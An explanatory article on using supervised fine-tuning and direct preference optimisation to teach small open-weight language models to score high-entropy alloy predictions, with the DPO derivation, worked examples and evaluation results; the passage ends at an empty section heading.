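# Teaching small language models expert judgement with preference pairs built from domain knowledge

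## How a small model can be given expert knowledge, and what preference training does

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, so that the model gives answers of the better kind more often. Developers have mostly used it to make chatbots helpful and safe, with people choosing the better answer. In a newer use, expert knowledge determines which answer is better. The better answer is one that a person or a larger model wrote using the rules of a specialist field, or one that agrees with a reference text. Developers hope that a model trained on enough of these pairs will judge new cases in line with the rules, even when the rules are not in its prompt.

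Most of these models are small, which in this field means roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough for the model to run on one or a few graphics processors. They are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and train them further. Customers can use a closed model such as GPT-5 only through its maker's service, and they pay for each use.

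Materials research is a typical case. Software can now propose thousands of new alloys, and an expert has to judge which of them a laboratory could make and which predicted properties are credible. *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this expert review as the bottleneck. A large closed model with access to a store of rules judges single candidates well, but each candidate needs a search, a long prompt and often several calls, so the cost grows with the number of candidates. A small model is cheap to call, but without the specialist knowledge it produces fluent assessments whose scores change from one run to the next.

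### Ways to supply the knowledge

Using a bigger model can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the original passage up to the missing name or date, could finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the model fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The drawback is that every later call has to run on the bigger model.

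Continued pretraining can add expert knowledge without making the model larger. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. A developer can resume it on textbooks and papers from one field. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) recommend either continued pretraining or retrieval for new knowledge. They reason that a model must see a fact many times to learn it reliably, a claim they take from earlier work and do not test themselves.

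In retrieval, a search system finds the relevant rule or document and adds it to the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. This suits knowledge that changes often, but it lengthens every prompt and works only if the model can use the retrieved text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, doubts that small models can. Given a passage containing the answer, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without retrieval, and it failed 41.6% of those it had previously got right. The net gain was about 4 percentage points, but when an ordinary search system supplied the passages, there was a net loss of about 3 points.

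Those figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey used older models, most of them compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. Looser marking raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The choice of passages is a bigger concern. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and a passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer, so some passages may well have mentioned the right name without settling the question. A short, relevant sheet of expert rules is easier to use than passages like these.

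The two remaining routes change the model's parameters using examples of the task itself. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Preference training uses pairs of good and bad answers, and its most common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers often run SFT first, then DPO.

Yu and colleagues make the boldest claim for this combination. Their framework, MaterEval, trains small models on pairs of assessments, one written with expert rules and one without. They argue that the bottleneck "lies not in insufficient model scale" but in the lack of a training mechanism that injects domain knowledge. If they are right, a hospital or laboratory that lacks a good small model needs a suitable training signal rather than more parameters. One could test this by training the small model, taking the rules away, and comparing it with the large one.

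Such a comparison needs a score, and many experimenters use the F1 score for tasks that sort cases into classes. Suppose 80 patients in a group have a condition, and a model flags 50 patients, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 0.8. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62, which is closer to the lower number than the ordinary average of 0.65. With several classes, experimenters often compute F1 for each class and average the results, which is called macro-F1. In question answering, the same formula is applied to words. Precision is then the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced.

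### Supervised fine-tuning and its trouble with new facts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole answer, π(y | x). SFT takes example answers and adjusts the parameters to minimise

L_SFT = −log π(y | x),

which is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens of the answer. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The training pressure therefore falls hardest on the words that the model did not expect. In an expert's answer those include the facts that the model does not have.

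How well this teaches depends heavily on what is in the answers. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten tones of voice, and a second model could match 96% of the answers to the right tone. When they trained it on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, it correctly answered 11% of the exam questions on them. They ran about 4,000 further experiments to find out why. Models learned facts better from question-and-answer pairs than from articles. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, and numbers were harder to retain than categories. Models that could state a fact on request often failed to use it in a longer chain of reasoning.

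This has mixed implications for teaching expert judgement. A specialist field may have few rules, and a developer can turn them into questions and answers. But many of the rules are numerical thresholds, and a judgement requires applying several in sequence. Gemini 1.5 is also much larger than the models discussed here, so a small model may do worse at all of this.

Teaching a model new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known from the start fell by about 15 points. When they trained it on known facts only, accuracy did not fall. The damage came from new names that resembled known ones. Invented places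 with city-like names made the model less accurate about real cities, while random identifiers did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. Penalising the model for drifting from a frozen snapshot of itself cut the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and it still learned the new facts almost as well.

Becker and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept unknown facts out of the training answers. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on each claim in a set of crowd-written answers, deleted the claims it could not reproduce, and fine-tuned on the rest. In biographies of 500 people, the share of the model's claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. They acknowledge that much of this gain comes from caution. The model declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and the number of supported claims fell by half.

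A strong teacher model with access to the rules can write assessments containing many claims that a small student model could not have made. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these assessments may teach the student the knowledge behind the claims, or may only teach it to sound knowledgeable.

### From pairs to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO. Before then, developers usually trained on preferences in two stages. They first trained a reward model to predict which answers people would choose, then trained the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores for its answers. The paper showed that one simple loss on the preference pairs can replace both stages. Below, y_w is the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, π the model being trained, and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy taken before preference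 training starts.

The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It supposes that every answer has an unseen score, the reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards decides how likely one answer is to win:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

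Suppose for a moment that the reward is known. A model that simply chased it could drift into strange text on which the reward is no longer reliable, so the usual goal subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model. Training should maximise the average, over the answers that the model itself produces, of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

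This problem has an exact solution. With some rearranging, the quantity to maximise becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best possible model is therefore that distribution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is the reference model with its answers reweighted according to their reward. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^5, or about 148. But an answer that has almost no probability under the reference model still needs a very large reward to become common.

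Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward: β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

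L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

There is no reward model left, and no answers to generate during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the derivation and points out that the penalty has not vanished either, since it survives in the two π_ref terms. (Yu and colleagues print the loss without those terms, although they state that they used the standard objective.)

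The gradient of the loss sets the direction in which each training step changes the parameters. A step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by β and by a weight, σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The weight is close to 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weight, which only raises one probability and lowers the other, the model's summaries of forum posts became one word repeated over and over.

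### One pair in numbers

We assume β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues and the value used in MaterEval. The log-ratio of an answer is log(π/π_ref), and the margin is β times the amount by which the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's.

| State of the pair | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
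| Moved the right way | +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Both less likely | −5 | −15 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Moved further | +15 | −15 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| Moved the wrong way | −5 | +5 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. When the log-ratios reach +5 and −5, the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the loss is 0.313, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27.

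A log-ratio of +5 means that the whole answer has become about 148 times as likely. Over a 300-token answer, that is an average rise of less than 2% in each token's probability. Because DPO can separate two long answers by changing each token's probability very slightly, a low loss is weak evidence that a model has learned the reasoning in the chosen answer.

The third row has the same loss as the second, although the chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start, because DPO constrains only the gap. Researchers call this drop in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement. The loss also never reaches zero, however wide the gap grows. With human choosers, disagreement limits the gap, because some people pick the other answer. If a pipeline always labels the rule-based answer as the winner, there is no disagreement, so only β, the learning rate and the number of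 passes over the data limit the gap.

### New content and selection

The loss doesn't measure truth or expertise, so whatever a model gains has to come from the pairs. A model can learn two different things from a pair.

Preference pairs can teach a model new content, because the chosen answer may contain something the model did not know, such as the range of values in which an alloy tends to form a single phase. The part of the DPO gradient that raises the chosen answer is the SFT gradient for that answer, scaled by β and the pair's weight, so DPO can teach this content just as SFT does. It presumably has the same difficulties with numbers, large sets of facts and damage to neighbouring knowledge. DPO's built-in penalty may reduce this damage; Kaplan and colleagues compare their own protective penalty to the one in preference training.

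The other is a signal to select among answers that the model could already give. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built pairs that carry almost nothing else. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the model they were going to train, scored each answer's truthfulness against Wikipedia, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen. The model wrote all the answers, and Wikipedia determined only which one was preferred, which is at most one bit of information per pair. In a second version, they ranked the answers by the model's own confidence in their claims, so the ranking used no outside reference. Both versions reduced factual errors.

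Better selection can only help if the model already holds the relevant knowledge. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but still failed to produce between a quarter and a third of them on direct questioning, so better selection could recover a lot. Models with 1 billion parameters lacked most of the facts, which leaves less to recover. These were encyclopaedia facts, though, and a small model may hold more of the general chemistry or medicine behind criteria for judging an alloy or a clinical note than the figures suggest. Still, the claim that parameters are not the bottleneck is better supported for tasks that need a modest set of rules on top of common knowledge than for tasks that need thousands of specific facts.

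Preference pairs can improve a model even when the chosen answers are poor. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks and used pairs in which both answers came from weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. Both runs used the same chosen answers, so the 8.4-point difference must come from the contrast with the rejected answers.

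Geng and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model that normally put about 6 bold headings in an answer. They trained it with DPO to favour answers with three headings over answers with two. After training, the model used 81 headings, turning nearly every word into one, because the pairs favoured more headings but set no upper limit.

When preference pairs are built from expert rules, an assessment written with the rules in view differs from one written without them in its reasoning, but probably also in length, vocabulary and how often it cites a threshold. DPO will amplify any difference that recurs across the pairs, so any of these could explain a rise in the trained model's scores. Comparing SFT on the chosen answers alone with DPO on the full pairs, both started from the same model, at least separates the effect of the chosen answers from the effect of contrasting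 them with the rejected ones. Testing the model on the rules themselves, separately from its judgements, can then show whether it learned any of their content.

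## From alloy-assessment rules to preference pairs

MaterEval makes its preference pairs by having a large model assess the same alloy twice, once with a list of rules in the prompt and once without. The assessment made with the rules, which Yu and colleagues call an informed judgement, becomes the chosen answer, and the other, a blind guess, becomes the rejected one. A small model, whose prompt never contains the rules, first learns to imitate the informed judgements through SFT, then learns through DPO to prefer them to the blind guesses.

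### The task

Most alloys consist mainly of one metal, such as iron in steel, with small amounts of other elements. A high-entropy alloy mixes several elements, usually five or more, in large and sometimes equal proportions. The number of possible recipes is enormous, and a modest change in the recipe or the processing can change how the atoms are arranged. Two common arrangements are face-centred cubic (FCC), which tends to make an alloy soft and easy to stretch, and body-centred cubic (BCC), which tends to make it harder. An alloy can also contain a mixture of arrangements or form brittle compounds.

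Metallurgists estimate the outcome from descriptors, which are numbers they compute from the recipe. *HEACalculator* (2026), an open-source Python tool, calculates sixteen of them. Three common ones are:

- Mixing entropy, ΔS_mix = −R Σ c_i ln c_i, where c_i is the fraction of atoms that belong to element i and R is the gas constant. It measures the disorder of the mixture, and a high value favours a single uniform solid. Five elements in equal amounts give 1.61R, the highest value possible with five.
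- Mixing enthalpy, ΔH_mix = 4 Σ c_i c_j H_ij, summed over all pairs of elements, where H_ij is the mixing enthalpy of the two elements alone. A strongly negative value means that some elements attract each other enough to form compounds, and a clearly positive one means that they tend to separate.
- Valence electron concentration, VEC = Σ c_i VEC_i, the average number of outer electrons per atom.

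*Spin Hall effect in the high-resistivity high-entropy alloy AlCrMoW* (2025) gives typical thresholds. The mixing enthalpy should lie between −15 and +5 kilojoules per mole. A VEC below 6.87 points to BCC, a VEC above 8 usually points to FCC, and values in between tend to give mixtures.

The VEC and mixing-entropy rules conflict for Fe28Ni21Al7Co18Cr26, one of the two alloys that Yu and colleagues discuss in detail. The numbers in the formula are atomic percentages. Iron has a VEC of 8, nickel 10, aluminium 3, cobalt 9 and chromium 6, so the alloy's VEC is 0.28 × 8 + 0.21 × 10 + 0.07 × 3 + 0.18 × 9 + 0.26 × 6 = 7.73, which is in the range for mixtures. But its mixing entropy is 1.53R, close to the maximum, which favours a single phase. Such conflicts are normal, and there is no single accepted rule for resolving them. *HEACalculator*, for example, implements eight published criteria for whether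 a recipe will form a uniform solid. An expert has to weigh several rough criteria against each other and consider how the alloy will be made.

Each MaterEval case contains a composition, processing conditions, computed descriptors and a property that another model has predicted. The assessor returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the prediction is to hold in a real experiment, and a short reason for the score. The predictions cover six properties: phase (the atomic arrangement), elongation (how far the alloy stretches before it breaks), ultimate tensile strength, microhardness, corrosion resistance and oxidation resistance.

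The teacher's instructions define a score of 1 as both a high likelihood of experimental success and strong consistency with existing knowledge of these alloys. The two usually go together, but an alloy that works despite breaking the known rules would deserve a high score for likelihood and a low one for consistency. A teacher with a list of rules in its prompt will probably give that alloy a lower score.

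### From papers to paired judgements

The pipeline has five automated stages. It begins by searching papers, professional databases and the web, and condensing the results into a library of rules. A rule may give the range of a descriptor in which a phase tends to form, explain the mechanism that links a descriptor to a property, or describe a warning sign, such as a processing route that does not fit the claimed result. The "expert rules" are therefore rules that software extracted from experts' writing, and Yu and colleagues describe no step in which a metallurgist checks them.

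The same group had already tried the idea with a closed model, GPT-4-Turbo. In *From Small Data Modeling to Large Language Model Screening*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose six search topics and gave the model 169 papers. It kept 46, combined their findings with web searches, and wrote a set of scoring rules. It also cut 1,030 candidate alloys to 362 and scored each one, at about three seconds per candidate. The researchers then made one of the three top-rated alloys. Its tensile strength was 1,085 megapascals (predicted 1,008), and it stretched by 23.8% (predicted 17%).

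This success is only weak evidence that the scoring works. A separate prediction model had selected all 1,030 candidates for their expected strength and elongation before GPT-4-Turbo saw any of them, and the researchers made no low-scoring alloy for comparison. They named the limited depth of general language models in specialist fields as a weakness and proposed building specialised ones, as MaterEval does.

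Once MaterEval has its rule library, a teacher model turns the rules into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Each question must make sense without reference to a particular alloy, so that it tests the rule rather than a case. Yu and colleagues added these 1,732 questions because a model trained only on open-ended assessments might learn to write plausible prose without learning the criteria. Zhao and colleagues found that models learn facts better from questions and answers than from articles, which gives some support to this choice.

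The pipeline then defines the space of possible alloys, draws candidates from it, and computes the descriptors for each one. It puts every candidate into the same format, so the small model receives the same kind of input in training and in use. The main dataset has 47,472 assessment samples, or 7,912 for each of the six properties.

For the informed judgements, the teacher's prompt contains the case, the rules for the property in question and, where the pipeline finds any, similar alloys that other researchers have already made and tested. The prompt asks the teacher to

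1. check the prediction against general knowledge of such alloys,
2. apply the rules,
3. compare the candidate with the known alloys, if there are any,
4. combine all of this into a score, and
5. justify the score.

The teacher writes out its reasoning and ends with a small block of structured text containing the score, to two decimal places, and a brief reason. A program can read the score from that block.

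The pipeline produces the blind guesses by giving a teacher the same case without the rules or the supporting evidence. Yu and colleagues expect these answers to be less stable and to rest more on what usually sounds right, but they do not claim that the answers are wrong. The label depends only on how the pipeline produced the answer, so a blind guess that reaches a sensible score by sound reasoning still goes into the dataset as the rejected answer.

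The small model's prompt contains the same case and request for a score, but omits the rules and the known alloys. Yu and colleagues describe the training as "rule-free", but the rules are absent only from this prompt. The quiz items restate them, and a teacher that applies a threshold in its reasoning will often mention it. With 7,912 samples per property, the important thresholds probably appear hundreds or thousands of times in the small model's training data. Becker and colleagues consider this kind of repetition necessary for learning a fact reliably.

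A known alloy may support only a handful of judgements, whereas a rule recurs across thousands of cases. When the teacher cites a tested alloy as evidence, SFT trains the student to produce the same citation without the record in its prompt. The student may memorise a few of these records. It may also learn to mention experimental support that it cannot check, much as the models of Kaplan and colleagues became less accurate after training on facts they did not know. Someone rebuilding the pipeline could avoid this risk by leaving the known alloys out of the teacher's prompt, but the scores would be less well supported.

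### The two training phases

Yu and colleagues trained six open-weight models: Tencent's Hunyuan at 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The SFT phase minimises the sum of two terms,

L_SFT = E[ −log π(y⁺ | x) ] + E[ −log π(y_Q | x_Q) ],

where E is an average over the data, x is a case, y⁺ is an informed judgement, x_Q is a quiz question and y_Q is its answer. As printed, the formula gives the quiz as much weight as the assessments. If the training program simply mixes the two datasets, which is the usual practice, quiz items make up only 3.5% of the examples. Anyone rebuilding the method should check this in the released code, because it decides how hard the training pushes on the rules themselves.

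Each informed judgement has a long form with the full reasoning and a short form with a concise verdict. A switch in the prompt selects between them, so one trained model has two modes. Yu and colleagues intend the short mode for a first pass over a large pool of candidates and the long mode for the few that survive. They call this fast and slow thinking. The short mode is much faster because the model generates text one token at a time and writes a few dozen tokens instead of several hundred.

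The second phase is DPO on 6,000 samples, 1,000 per property. Some are SFT cases on which the model still had a high loss, meaning it gave the teacher's informed judgement a low probability. The rest are new candidates that Yu and colleagues added to widen coverage. They do not give the ratio between the two sources.

Choosing high-loss cases focuses the preference training on what the student has not yet learned, but it probably also raises the share of teacher errors among the chosen answers. The loss may be high because the case is hard, because the teacher cited an obscure alloy, or because the teacher made a mistake to which the student, after training on thousands of better examples, assigned a low probability. Having another teacher assess the high-loss cases could catch some of these mistakes with little extra work.

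The main settings were as follows. The update counts are estimates from the dataset sizes, and the SFT count would roughly double if the long and short forms count as separate examples.

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 47,472 assessments, 1,732 quiz items | 6,000 preference samples |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 3 |
| Examples per update | 128 | 128 |
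| Updates, roughly | 1,150 | 140 |
| β | none | 0.1 |

Training runs on a single server with eight Nvidia H20 processors. In SFT, each processor handles 4 examples at a time and accumulates four such batches before an update, which gives the 128 examples per update (4 × 4 × 8). Yu and colleagues give the figure as 128 tokens, but this must be a slip, since a single assessment is longer than that. In both phases, the learning rate rises during the first tenth of training and then declines along a cosine curve.

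DPO makes about an eighth as many updates as SFT, at a twentieth of the learning rate. Both use AdamW, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so DPO can move the parameters only around a hundredth as far. Any gain from DPO therefore comes from a small adjustment to a model that SFT has already changed a great deal.

Yu and colleagues print the DPO loss as

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) ] ),

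where y⁻ is the blind guess. The missing reference model would matter to anyone who coded the formula as printed. Under standard DPO every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Under the printed version the starting margin depends on how probable the two texts already are. Suppose the log-probability of the informed judgement is −200 and that of the blind guess is −230. The margin is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, the weight is 0.05, and training almost ignores the pair. If the informed judgement is much longer, with a log-probability of −400 against −250, the margin is −15, the weight is close to 1, and the model gets a strong push towards long answers simply because they are long. Most likely Yu and colleagues ran the standard loss, as they state, and simplified it on the page.

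The reference model for standard DPO would be a copy of the student taken after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers in a pair from that model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they advise first training the reference model on the chosen answers, which narrows the gap between the text in the pairs and the text the model would write itself. MaterEval's pairs come from a teacher, and its SFT phase roughly follows this advice for the informed judgements. It doesn't narrow the gap for the blind guesses, so the student may learn to avoid a style of answer it had mostly stopped producing.

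### Two alloys, with and without the rules

Yu and colleagues published several models' judgements on two alloys. They selected both as illustrations, so the cases show what the rules and the training can do, but not how often they do it. A manufacturer would apply both alloys by laser cladding, in which a laser melts material onto a surface and the thin molten layer cools quickly.

| | Fe28Ni21Al7Co18Cr26, phase | Fe10Ni20Al27Mo26Cu18, corrosion resistance |
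|---|---|---|
| Large model with the rules | DeepSeek-R1: 0.24 | GPT-5: 0.86 |
| Same model without the rules | DeepSeek-R1: 0.73 | GPT-5: 0.38 |
| Small model before training | Hunyuan-7B: 0.85 | Qwen3-8B: 0.75 |
| Small model after training | Hunyuan-7B: 0.28 | Qwen3-8B: 0.82 |

The models scored a prediction that the iron-nickel-aluminium-cobalt-chromium alloy would be FCC. Without the rules, DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model, gave 0.73 despite mentioning some doubts, citing the high mixing entropy, an approximate VEC criterion and the alloy's resemblance to well-known FCC alloys. With the rules, it weighed the high entropy and similar atomic sizes against two unfavourable descriptors, a high electron hole number and a PSFE of 52%, and gave 0.24. The untrained Hunyuan-7B produced generic arguments for FCC, added that rapid cooling would help, and did not follow the required output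 format. After training, it emphasised the same two unfavourable descriptors as DeepSeek-R1 had with the rules and gave almost the same score.

In metallurgy, PSFE stands for paired sigma-forming element content, as Silva, Bertoli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computational thermodynamics-guided alloy design and phase stability*, though Yu and colleagues describe the figure as a sign of "strong phase separation tendencies". PSFE helps to predict the sigma phase, a usually brittle compound that can form when such alloys spend time at 600 to 1,000 °C. To compute it, one adds up the elements on each side of the sigma-forming pairs and doubles the smaller total. This alloy has 26% chromium on one side and a combined 46% iron and cobalt on the other, so its PSFE is 2 × 26 = 52%, which matches the figure in the case. An alloy is prone to the sigma phase if its PSFE is above 40% and its VEC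 is between 6.88 and 7.84. This one has a VEC of 7.73, so it meets both conditions.

The low score is therefore justified, even if the explanation for it is wrong. If the misreading of PSFE comes from the rule library and not just from the write-up, the student has learned the correct response to PSFE values along with a wrong interpretation of them. The calculation also shows that a short program with two formulas could have flagged this alloy. Training a language model is worthwhile for cases where the criteria conflict and must be weighed against each other.

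This alloy may be one of those cases, because the sigma rule does not settle whether it would really fail. Silva and colleagues held three related alloys at 900 to 1,100 °C for 20 hours, and all three stayed FCC. One has a nominal PSFE of 50% and a VEC of 7.85, just outside the sigma-prone zone. This result agrees with the rule, but it also shows how close an alloy that passes the rule can be to one that fails. Laser cladding leaves much less than 20 hours for a compound to form, so the untrained Hunyuan's point about rapid cooling was reasonable. A VEC of 7.73 still suggests a mixture rather than pure FCC. A score below 0.5 therefore seems right, but 0.24 seems rather low without an experiment to support it.

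In the corrosion case, the rules raised GPT-5's score for the alloy from 0.38 to 0.86. The favourable factors in its assessment with the rules were a very high pitting-resistance number of 85.8 and a 53% content of passivating elements (P), which form a thin protective film on the surface. These elements were aluminium (27%) and molybdenum (26%). The unfavourable factors were a large difference in electronegativity between the elements and the risk that copper would separate out. The assessment without the rules used similar indicators but weighted them differently.

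The two cases move the score in opposite directions, and a good set of preference pairs needs both. If the blind guesses were nearly always too high, DPO could reward the student for lowering every score, just as Geng and colleagues' model learned to add headings without limit. Yu and colleagues do not report the average difference between chosen and rejected scores over the 6,000 pairs, but anyone could compute it from the released dataset in a few minutes. The score takes up only a few tokens in each answer, and the DPO loss gives those tokens no special weight, so most of the preference signal comes from the reasoning around them.

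The untrained Qwen3-8B gave the second alloy 0.75, only 0.11 below GPT-5 with the rules, even though it misread P as phosphorus, which the alloy does not contain. GPT-5 without the rules understood more of the input, but its score was off by 0.48. After training, Qwen took P to be the total share of passivating elements, weighed it against the electronegativity difference and gave 0.82. The score rose by only 0.07, but the reasoning was now close to the teacher's.

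Training partly taught the student what the descriptors mean. The input listed a value for P, and the untrained model could not interpret the letter. A one-line definition of each descriptor in the prompt would have fixed this without training, adding a few dozen tokens per call. Testing the untrained models with these definitions would show how much of the benefit comes from learning what the descriptors mean and how much from learning to weigh them, which is the harder part of an expert's judgement.

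## What the alloy results show and what they were measured against

After training, the small models' scores were much closer to the reference scores than those of GPT-5 without the rules. Yu and colleagues tested the models on 300 alloy cases that were not in the training data, 50 for each of the six properties. The reference score for each case was the average of six scores, three from GPT-5 and three from DeepSeek-R1, both with the rules in the prompt. Each model under test also scored every case three times, but without the rules, and Yu and colleagues used the average of its three scores. They conclude that small models are "approaching the performance of rule-based closed-source LLMs".

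### The measures

The results use a scale of 0 to 100. The mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's scores and the reference scores, whether the model's scores are too high or too low. A model that gives 70 and 40 where the reference scores are 80 and 45 has a mean absolute error of 7.5.

R², the coefficient of determination, compares a model with a very simple guesser that gives every alloy the average reference score:

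R² = 1 − Σ(s_i − μ_i)² / Σ(μ_i − μ̄)²,

where s_i is the model's score for case i, μ_i is the reference score and μ̄ is the average of all the reference scores. A perfect model gets 1, the simple guesser gets 0, and a model can do worse than that. GPT-5 without the rules has an R² of 0.60 and a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 15.4. Together these imply that the reference scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the simple guesser's root-mean-square error would also be 24. Untrained Hunyuan-7B manages 23.

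Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between several scores for the same case. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within cases to the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the cases. Researchers normally use it to compare different raters, such as two doctors reading the same scans. Here the scores come from three runs of one model, so a high alpha means only that the model's scores are consistent, which they can be even if it makes the same mistake every time. A simpler measure of repeatability is the share of cases on which all three scores fall within 5 points of each other.

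| Model | Mean absolute error | R² | Alpha | Three runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with rules | in the reference | – | 0.96 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with rules | in the reference | – | 0.93 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 11.27 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.39 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 14.25 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.68 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.16 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 8% |
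| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 18.26 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 1% |
| Hunyuan-7B, untrained | 18.77 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 7.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 6.37 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 5.67 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 33% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, trained | 7.32 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Hunyuan-4B, trained | 6.57 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Hunyuan-7B, trained | 5.76 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 31% |

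All six trained models beat every large model that lacked the rules, by more than chance can explain. Trained Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 differ by 5.6 points, while the published errors imply a sampling uncertainty, over 300 cases, of about 0.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.6 for GPT-5.

Larger models still do better after training. From 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the error of the trained Qwen3 models falls by more than a quarter, and the share of cases with three similar scores rises from 6% to 33%. But training matters much more than size in this range, since the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model has less than half the error of the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. This supports the claim that scale is not the main bottleneck, at least for imitating these scores. Yu and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear where the improvement would stop.

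The error can't fall to zero, because the reference is noisy. Two runs of GPT-5 with the rules differ by 5.3 points on average for the same alloy, and two runs of DeepSeek-R1 by 6.3. This noise doesn't fully explain Qwen3-8B's error of 5.7, despite the similar size, because averaging several runs removes much of it. If noise were the only difference between Qwen3-8B and the reference, the root-mean-square error would be about 3 points, but it is 7.7. The difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 when both have the rules would be a more useful comparison, but the published results don't include it.

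The results also don't show whether each model tends to score too high or too low. A column called "absolute bias" should show this, but it equals the mean absolute error in every row, presumably because the calculation removed the signs before averaging. If GPT-5 without the rules scored every alloy 10 points too high, it would still rank them perfectly. A laboratory could still use it to pick the best fifty candidates, and one that needed actual scores could correct the shift with a few examples. A rank correlation would have been a fairer comparison for screening.

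### What each phase of training added

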